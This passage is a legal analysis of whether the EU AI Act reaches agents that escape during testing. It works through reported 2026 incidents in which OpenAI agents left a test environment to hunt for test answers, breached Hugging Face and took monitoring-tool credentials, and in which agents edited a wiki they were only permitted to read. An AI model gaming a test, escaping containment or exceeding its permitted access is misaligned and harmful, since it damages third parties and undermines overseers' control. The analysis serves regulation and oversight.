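The Act applies to an agent that escapes during testing if the model inside it is already on the EU market. If the laboratory has never released the model, the Act probably doesn't apply, unless the laboratory also uses the model in its business. The Commission takes a broader view, which fits the purpose of Chapter V better than its wording. No court has decided the question, which has no longer been hypothetical since the summer of 2026.

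### The incidents of 2026

In July, during a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI, agents built on two of its models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The agents were looking for the answers to the test, according to the American law firm Faegre Drinker. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

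The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) takes these figures from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Inside OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials. They don't seem to have stolen customer data, but the source for this is an AI-generated summary, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026).

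An internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its records and reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 18 September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) adds that the model had treated the route it used to get in as part of the test.

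Two earlier incidents came to light only in September. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents started posting on a disused German-language wiki that they had permission to read but not edit, and they left about 18,000 messages. Also in May, OpenAI agents used RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. OpenAI and outside researchers give very different accounts of how the agents used it.

### Was GPT-5.6 Sol already on the market?

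The Hugging Face breach involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI hadn't released. OpenAI's report found that this "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident" (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

Sol was on the EU market by the end of July. Before the enforcement powers began, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, described it as a released product that was available in Europe and whose provider has duties under the Act. But the German broadcaster DW dated the launch of GPT-5.6 only to "earlier this month", meaning July. The breach happened before 16 July, so the launch may have come a few days before or after it.

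OpenAI's duties during the test depend on whether Sol was released before the breach. The Act's main exemption for testing ends when a model goes on the market, so if Sol had already been released, OpenAI had to assess and reduce its systemic risks even while testing it further. If Sol was released after the breach, OpenAI can argue that both models were still in development.

Whether the escape came before or after release matters less for incident reporting, because the Code counts the reporting deadline from when the provider learns that its model was involved. OpenAI acknowledged its models' involvement on 21 July, and it had very probably launched Sol by then.

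### Did the laboratories lose control?

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier thought the Act reaches agents that escape during testing, before release. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), he responded to the news about the wiki by saying it was "not the first time that control over AI agents has been lost". Under the Code, losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model is enough to count as loss of control.

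In July, OpenAI clearly failed to direct its agents reliably, since they attacked a company that had no part in the test. It is less clear that OpenAI lost the ability to shut them down. Constantin describes staff who chose to let a test continue, not agents that resisted being stopped. But the agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert and administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. Agents with such access might be able to hide what they do or keep themselves running.

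The Google incident is a weaker example. If the model treated three real companies as part of the exercise, a clearer description of the exercise might have prevented most of the trouble. The wiki incident is a better example in one respect, because the agents got around an explicit restriction, though they did much less damage than at Hugging Face.

Loss of control must still meet the conditions in Article 3(65) to count as a systemic risk. OpenAI's most powerful model played a part in the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that the breach depended on advanced capabilities but doesn't prove it. OpenAI could check by running a swap test with proper containment, which the original test lacked.

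The conditions about market impact and spread are easier to meet here than in most cyber-attacks, because companies download models and datasets from Hugging Face and build them into their own products. In July the agents copied code, but if they had secretly altered a popular model instead, the change could have passed into every product built on it. That would satisfy even the literal reading of "across the value chain", so the risk could be systemic even though the actual damage was limited.

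However, Article 3(65) covers only risks specific to the capabilities of *general-purpose AI models*, and the Act's definition of that term leaves out some unreleased models. A risk that only a research model creates may therefore not be a systemic risk, however dangerous the model is. The same risk could become systemic when the laboratory releases a model with the same abilities.

### The case against applying the Act

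Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Nobody owes Chapter V duties for a model that falls under this exclusion. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the first enforcement steps, points out that two other definitions have the same effect. A "provider" is somebody who places a model on the market, and "placing on the market" means supplying it there for the first time.

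Article 2(8) separately exempts "any research, testing or development activity" from the Act until the model is on the market or the system is in service. Küsters therefore concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the most consequential AI security incident so far probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, took the same view in comments published in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Scannell said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it had escaped from a test. The argument that escape counts as being put into service is even weaker for models than for agents, because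 under the Act only a system can be put into service.

Article 2(8) doesn't exempt "testing in real world conditions", but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the provision applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test. The wording gives the Commission little support for treating such an escape as real-world testing, even though Hugging Face's servers were real. Article 3(57) defines this kind of testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data on whether it meets the Act's requirements. A hospital trying out a diagnostic system on its patients fits that definition, but an unplanned escape doesn't.

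A laboratory would get less help from Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems developed and put into service for the *sole* purpose of scientific research. A university's experimental model could qualify, but a company that sells AI products will struggle to show that it built its best model only for science. OpenAI could not show that for Sol.

The Act's remedies also suggest that legislators were thinking of released products. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the market, but these measures don't make sense for a model that was never released. An escape during testing could still cause legal problems for the developer, but it wouldn't mean that the developer had put the model on the market.

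### The case for applying it

The European Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. The best argument for this view in the Act's articles is that Article 55(1)(b) covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", which includes testing.

But a duty to consider risks from development may begin only when the model is released. Suppose someone tampers with a model's training data, and the finished model later inserts security flaws into its customers' software. That risk stems from development, and the provider can be responsible for it after release even if it had no duties before then. On this reading, Article 55(1)(b) describes where risks come from, while Articles 2(8) and 3(63) determine when the duty begins.

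Two recitals support the Commission's position. Recital 114 calls for model evaluations "in particular prior to" the first placing on the market. Under Recital 115, a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". This wording strongly suggests that some incidents during development are reportable, but it could refer only to development after release, because laboratories continue to develop models after releasing them. A recital also can't override Article 2(8) if the article is clear.

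The Code of Practice also covers a model's whole lifecycle, including before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, so the Commission can fairly ask whether they kept their commitments during these tests. But the Code can't extend the Act to a model that the Act doesn't cover.

Suppose a laboratory starts training a model in March, its agents break into another company in June, and it releases the model in September. On the Commission's view, the duties begin in March and the laboratory may have broken them by June. On the strict view, they begin in September. From then on, the laboratory must take the June break-in into account when it assesses the model, but it can't be in breach for what it failed to do in June. If it cancels the release, on the strict view it has no Chapter V duties for that model.

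That last result is awkward because it gives a laboratory a legal advantage if it keeps its most dangerous model to itself. Legislators may have accepted this drawback when they chose to protect research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts haven't agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release.

A Commission official took a narrower view, telling Euronews anonymously that "we won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Euronews notes that Hugging Face operates globally and that the incident affected customers in the EU. It also says the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

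This would limit enforcement to the cases that matter most to outsiders, but it has little support in the text. Under Article 3(65), an impact on the Union market is one of the conditions for a *risk* to be systemic. A model is placed on the market only if somebody supplies it, so an unreleased model that affects the market still hasn't been placed on it. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that the duties begin with pre-training. The two are compatible only if the Commission believes it has the power to enforce during testing and has decided not to use it.

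### When internal use counts as a release

Internal use provides a stronger argument for applying the Act to some unreleased models. Andrš argues that companies can't assume a model falls outside the Act just because it stays in-house. A laboratory may never sell its best model but let hundreds of employees, or thousands of agents, work with it every day.

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models support this argument. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include using it internally for work the company needs in order to offer a product or service to others, and using it internally in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU.

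Suppose a laboratory in California uses an unreleased model to write and check most of the code for a chatbot it sells in Europe. If the laboratory could no longer run the chatbot without the model, that use is arguably essential, and the model would count as being on the market. If the laboratory only tests the model and studies the results, nobody outside depends on it and the exemptions apply. Either case could apply to OpenAI's research model, depending on what else OpenAI used it for, since its role in a cybersecurity test isn't enough for it to count as being on the market.

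The idea comes from recital 97, which exempts a model used purely internally if the use isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect people's rights. The recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations under this Regulation". Read literally, this sentence would cover even a purely internal model if it is advanced enough. But it refers to *general-purpose AI models* with systemic risk, so it doesn't obviously include a research model that Article 3(63) excludes from that category.

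The exclusion is ambiguous. A model may be "used for research" because researchers are studying it, or because it does research for them, such as designing experiments for the next model. The next words, "development or prototyping", suggest the first meaning, since a prototype is something people are working on. If so, a model that researchers regularly use to do their work is not excluded merely because that work is research.

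Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reaches a similar result for Article 2(8), reading the exemption as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. It identifies the main weakness of this position as the wording of the article on the Act's scope, which applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the market but mentions "putting into service" only for AI systems. A laboratory could therefore argue that internal use at most puts a system into service and leaves the model outside Chapter V.

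The Act may also cover the research model if it came from the same large pre-training run as a model that OpenAI had already released. The AI Office could then rely on the Commission's guidelines to treat it as a new version of that model. Article 2(8) would offer little protection in that case, because the model would count as already on the market. The AI Office can ask OpenAI for training records that would show whether the two models share a pre-training run.

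A limited release can also place a model on the market. The Act's definition of making a model available covers supply for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A laboratory that gives a few invited European companies access to a model has probably placed it on the market, so its later tests of that model aren't exempt.

### What counts as a serious incident

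The duty to report incidents doesn't depend on whether a risk is systemic. Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55(1)(c), which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes, requires the report "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The Code gives deadlines in days and adds a category.

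| Result of the incident | Deadline in the Code | Does the Hugging Face breach fit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Hardly, since Hugging Face contained the attack |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Yes |
| Death | 10 days | No |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Perhaps, if stolen code and repair costs are serious harm to property |

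The second row fits best, but Article 3(49) doesn't list cybersecurity breaches. A company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it must report a break-in only if the break-in causes one of the four harms in the Act. That argument is difficult for OpenAI to make because it has signed. If OpenAI first learned on 16 July that its own models were responsible, it had until 21 July to report.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Küsters thinks instead that the testing exemption probably covers the breach. There is good reason to side with Bastians and Herbosch, because GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that took part in the attack, was already on the market.

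The next escape might involve only unreleased models, in which case the provider could rely on the exemption however much damage they did. Or a released model might escape without doing measurable damage, and there would be no serious incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* makes this second point about the wiki, noting that there is no obvious reporting deadline when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but with no concrete consequence.

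This gap matters because an escape without damage may be the best warning a laboratory gets. OpenAI's models were reaching the internet in May, well before they attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to report that to the AI Office immediately, someone outside the company could have asked why the test was still running in July.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company didn't file a formal report on the RubyGems incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

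Whether OpenAI had to report what its agents did at RubyGems depends partly on disputed facts. Independent researchers say the agents tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI says they carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim. On OpenAI's account, there was no serious incident. Even if the researchers are right, an attempt that harmed nobody looks more like a near miss than a serious incident.

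News reports conflict on whether OpenAI filed an incident report about the German wiki. The Next Web, citing Reuters, writes that Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report on the wiki but wouldn't say when. Euractiv wrote later in September that OpenAI hadn't reported the wiki. The Brussels Times quotes Regnier only as having received "an incident report from OpenAI", which could also mean the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI probably did file a report on the wiki at some point, because the Reuters account is more specific and names its source.

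If so, the timing matters. The agents began posting in May, and OpenAI publicly confirmed the incident on 5 September, after outside researchers had described it. Reuters found that the company's leadership had known for weeks. A report made only after the incident became public would look slow under a "without undue delay" standard, assuming the standard applied to an incident in which nobody lost anything.

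Euractiv infers from these cases that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly. That is plausible, though the law allows a narrow reading. In mid-September OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster. But at the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

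### What the Commission has done so far

The Hugging Face breach happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but the duties for systemic-risk models, including incident reporting, had already applied for almost a year (law blog Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

The gap could still protect a company from a fine. Article 101, which provides for fines on model providers, began to apply only on 2 August 2026, and EU law generally bars penalties that didn't exist when somebody acted. The Commission would have a stronger case against failures that continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that a laboratory never corrected or a report it still hadn't sent.

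The Commission's first public reaction was mild. On 31 July, senior officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). By the end of August, the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. Huxiu reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among them.

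Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes two October speeches in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, explained the requests. On 9 October, she told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to the providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments that they can't break out of. On 14 October, in Dublin, she said that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules", again without naming a company.

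Euronews reported the same day that the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. It also reported that experts on the scientific panel had warned of inadequate security at leading laboratories and feared that many incidents go unreported.

These requests are useful even if the Commission is wrong about testing. Both companies have models on the EU market, so the Commission can ask how they assess and contain those models. It can also fine a provider for supplying incomplete information, however the courts rule on research models.

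On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organisations based in the EU. Its spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". As of 6 December, the Commission hadn't announced an investigation.

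Bloomberg's sources also hinted at the legal argument, saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is more promising than treating an escape as a release. The Commission could argue that OpenAI was required to assess Sol's risks, including what agents built on Sol might do during further testing, and that the warnings of May and June showed the assessment was inadequate. It would still have to prove that Sol was on the market at the relevant time. For a breach by the research model alone, the Commission would again have to argue about internal use and the meaning of "development".

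It is harder to say what the Commission should demand if it wins. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider ordered to withdraw a model can say it has switched to another one. Pandit suggests clarifying which safeguards regulators could require, such as restricting internet access until a laboratory has fixed its safety problems. Such safeguards would do more good than a recall when agents escape during testing.

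Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office already has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Euronews (2026) that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and shouldn't deal only with cyber offence and loss of control. The first planned investigations concern those two risks, although the same providers must also look for threats to fundamental rights and to society.

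## Do other EU laws already cover harm from agents?

A laboratory could accept that Article 3(65) leaves out most harm done by agents but argue that this matters little because other EU laws cover that harm. This argument has some merit. The law firm Steptoe describes agents as "already subject to extensive regulation under EU law", and Nannini and colleagues examine eight EU laws that can apply to agents alongside the AI Act.

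But most of these laws bind the companies that build, sell or use agents, not the laboratory that trained the model. They deal fairly well with small accidents but do much less about large cyber-attacks, because none of them requires a laboratory to check before release whether its model can carry one out.

### The ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned systems that deliberately manipulate or deceive people, or exploit weaknesses linked to age, disability or poverty, in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. A sales agent would break the ban if it tried to get pensioners to transfer their savings by telling them a grandchild had been arrested. The company that sells such an agent and the company that uses it are both responsible. The ban doesn't cover agents that hack, crash markets or delete files without deceiving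 anyone.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026. A provider can break them without intending its system to produce such material, if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly do so without major technical changes and the provider hasn't installed reasonable safeguards.

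Legislators have put a duty to prevent misuse into the rules for AI systems, but that duty doesn't cover hacking. Article 5 doesn't stop a start-up from selling a coding agent that has no safeguards against use in cyber-attacks.

### When a general-purpose agent is high-risk

Providers of high-risk systems have to deal with risks before they sell the product, so their duties come closer to those in Article 55. Some of these duties are hard to meet with agents. The law firm CMS points out that a provider must log what the system does and make human oversight possible, although agents are attractive mainly because they work without much supervision. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements. If regulators agree, companies won't be able to sell some agents for sensitive uses.

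However, the provider's risk assessment covers dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, not to market stability. Most agents also aren't clearly high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would classify more agents as high-risk, depending on how providers describe their products. Suppose a start-up advertises an office agent that can "handle any job in your company". Its terms of service forbid using the agent for hiring, but its demonstration video shows the agent ranking CVs. Under the draft, the agent is high-risk. It would not be high-risk if the start-up sold it only for bookkeeping and clearly ruled out hiring in every document.

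The start-up couldn't avoid the duties by splitting the CV ranking among five small agents either. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission would treat linked systems as a single system if each one's output influences the decision.

None of this helps much against criminals. The European Commission states that reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside a system's intended purpose, so a coding agent doesn't become high-risk just because criminals could foreseeably use it to break into hospitals.

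The guidelines are only a draft, and even a final version wouldn't be binding. The high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, and companies still lack most of the technical standards for complying with them. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

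The Digital Omnibus added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a list of codes that testing bodies use to describe which technologies they can assess. The code creates no duties for companies that build agents.

### Duties along the supply chain

Article 25 determines who has a provider's duties when several companies contribute to a high-risk system. Suppose a shop buys the bookkeeping agent and uses it to rank job applicants anyway. The shop may take on a provider's duties because it changed the agent's purpose (DLA Piper, 2026), and the start-up is then no longer the provider of that particular system.

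Under the amended Article 25(2), the original provider normally has to give the new one technical documents, tell it about the agent's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give it access for testing. But a provider that clearly ruled out high-risk uses doesn't have to do any of this, so the shop could end up with a provider's duties and little of the information it needs to meet them.

Article 25(4) does apply to the laboratory. When a start-up builds a high-risk system from another company's parts, the two companies must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the start-up needs to comply. The 2026 amendment expressly adds AI models to the list of parts. It exempts open-source tools but not open-source general-purpose models, and it allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

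This duty is useful but narrow. If the start-up needs to know how often the model misreads CVs, the laboratory has to help it find out. If no one builds a high-risk system, the laboratory doesn't have to sign anything. Article 25 doesn't require the laboratory to search its model for dangers in either case, and it applies from the same postponed dates as the other high-risk rules.

### Security, finance, data and liability

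**The Cyber Resilience Act** is the EU's law on the security of digital products. Manufacturers must sell secure software and hardware, fix weaknesses for a period that is normally at least five years, and report a weakness within 24 hours if attackers are exploiting it. The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and the main duties follow on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The law doesn't apply to software that a company writes only for its own use, or to a standalone web app that people open in a browser, as CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* explains. It would probably cover a coding agent that customers install, but not one they use only through a website. The law should make agents harder to hijack, but owners could still use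 a secure agent to attack somebody else.

**The NIS2 Directive** requires medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors, such as hospitals, power companies and water suppliers, to protect their networks and report serious incidents. Member states had to apply it from October 2024, though many passed their national laws late. Steptoe notes that organisations using agents may have to include them in their security planning. NIS2 protects the likely targets of an attack, but it does not require a laboratory to limit what its model can do for attackers, and it leaves out most small companies.

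**DORA**, the EU regulation on digital resilience in the financial sector, has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and investment firms to test their systems, report major failures and manage the risks of depending on technology suppliers. EU supervisors can also oversee suppliers that are critical to the sector, which could one day include an AI laboratory. But DORA is mainly about keeping technology secure and running, so it does less to address the harm a working model could cause by giving every bank the same bad advice.

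**Data protection law**, chiefly the GDPR, has applied since May 2018 to companies that handle personal data, which includes most companies that use office agents. They must protect the data against accidental loss as well as theft, and may collect it only for specified purposes. Steptoe sees a difficulty with the second rule, because an agent may itself choose which data to gather and combine. The law doesn't protect data that isn't about people, such as recipes and source code.

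**The new Product Liability Directive** makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, including software, without requiring the victim to prove negligence. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A laboratory could also be liable, because the directive applies to makers of defective components. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely for business, or the loss of data they don't use for work.

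### Three cases

Concrete cases make it easier to judge the argument that other laws fill the gap. In the first group of rows in the table below, criminals use a coding agent to attack hospitals in a dozen member states. In the trading case, agents at 300 banks and investment firms run on the same model, misread the same news and all sell at once. In the office case, an accounting firm's agent deletes the records of a client, a bakery.

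| Case | Law | Who is responsible | Before or after the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital attack | NIS2 | The hospitals | Before, by protecting their networks; after, by reporting the attack |
| Hospital attack | Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of the software that the agent breaks into | Mostly before, but the main duties start only in December 2027 |
| Hospital attack | Criminal law | The attackers | After |
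| Trading crash | DORA | The banks and investment firms | Before, by testing systems and checking suppliers; after, by reporting failures |
| Trading crash | MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services | The firms and the exchanges | Before, through limits on automated trading; during the crash, by halting trading |
| Deleted records | Data protection law | The accounting firm and companies that process data for it | Both, but only for personal data |
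| Deleted records | Contract law | The accounting firm, which may have a claim against the start-up | After |
| Deleted records | Product Liability Directive | Nobody, because the bakery is a business | Not applicable |

The other laws cover the hospital attack least well. They require hospitals to defend themselves, and they punish the attackers if the police can find them. But a hospital can't prepare properly for a new capability that nobody has told it about. An injured patient might sue the laboratory, arguing that a model without adequate safeguards is a defective component, but the directive is too new for any court to have ruled on this.

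Existing EU laws partly cover the trading crash. MiFID II was written with automated trading in mind, and halting an exchange for a few minutes can stop a crash whatever kind of program started it. But each firm tests only its own agents. A bank might find that its agents would sell 1% of its shares after a worrying headline and consider that prudent. It can't find out that 299 other firms' agents would do the same within the same minute. MiFID II and DORA also don't bind ordinary companies, so they don't cover the agents that 2,000 companies use to manage their spare cash in the earlier bank run example.

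Article 55 is least needed in the case of the deleted records. The accounting firm chose the agent, gave it access and promised to look after the bakery's data. If the firm has to compensate the bakery, it has a good reason to keep backups and require approval for deletions. The bakery might not be fully compensated, since contracts often limit liability, but testing by the laboratory wouldn't change that.

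### What only Article 55 requires

If Article 55 didn't cover harm done by agents, no EU law would require a laboratory to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release and reduce the dangers it found. A laboratory that sold its own agent would have some duties as the maker of that product. For a coding agent, these would mostly concern transparency and the security of the agent itself.

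The prospect of lawsuits might still make a laboratory careful. That incentive is weak when the victims are companies, which can't use the Product Liability Directive, or when nobody can prove which model the attackers used. It also depends on the laboratory being able to pay, and the damage from a major attack could exceed a small laboratory's total assets.

Other EU laws also leave a gap when harm is spread over many small users. Suppose 100,000 small companies use the same office agent. Like the agent that found an administrator's password, it occasionally gets around an access limit, and it damages some files. Each company loses €800 a year on average, which adds up to €80 million, but few would hire a lawyer over that amount. Most are too small for NIS2 to cover. Many would blame their own staff, because they can't see that the same thing is happening at other companies. The start-up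 and the laboratory are much better placed to notice the pattern.

Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands problem". They argue that duties to pass on information don't solve it, because responsibility is still split among the companies that develop and use the agent. Article 55 would give one of those companies a clear duty to look for the danger, but only if the risk met the definition in Article 3(65). An impact on the Union market of €80 million a year might well be too small, in which case Article 55 wouldn't impose that duty even if the definition were read broadly.

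### Would a broad reading duplicate duties?

Laboratories can object that a broad reading would make several companies do the same work. In the trading case, the banks already test their agents and the exchanges already prepare for crashes. If the laboratory also had to assess the risk of a crash, customers would most likely pay for the extra work.

A broad reading could also make the laboratory responsible for other people's choices, such as a bank's decision to let its agents trade without tight limits. If banks expected the laboratory to catch every problem, they might become less careful.

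Legislators also worry about duplication. The Digital Omnibus lets the Commission limit the high-risk duties where product laws already protect people equally well, but it adds no similar provision to Article 55. The AI Act specifies when a large platform's compliance with the Digital Services Act is enough. If legislators had wanted NIS2 or DORA to replace a laboratory's duties, they could have said so explicitly.

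The laboratory and the banks also duplicate less of each other's work than it seems, because no bank can see on its own that copies of the model all sell at once. If the laboratory's simulations show this happening, it can warn every bank, which costs much less than having 300 banks look for the problem separately.

A bank keeps all its duties under DORA, and Article 55 does not make the laboratory pay for the bank's mistakes. The Commission can fine the laboratory only for its own failures, such as skipping a risk assessment.

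Because of the capability condition in Article 3(65), the laboratory does not have to assess most mistakes like the one that lost the bakery's records. The objection would be much stronger if the laboratory had to assess that loss too, because the accounting firm and the start-up could prevent it more easily.
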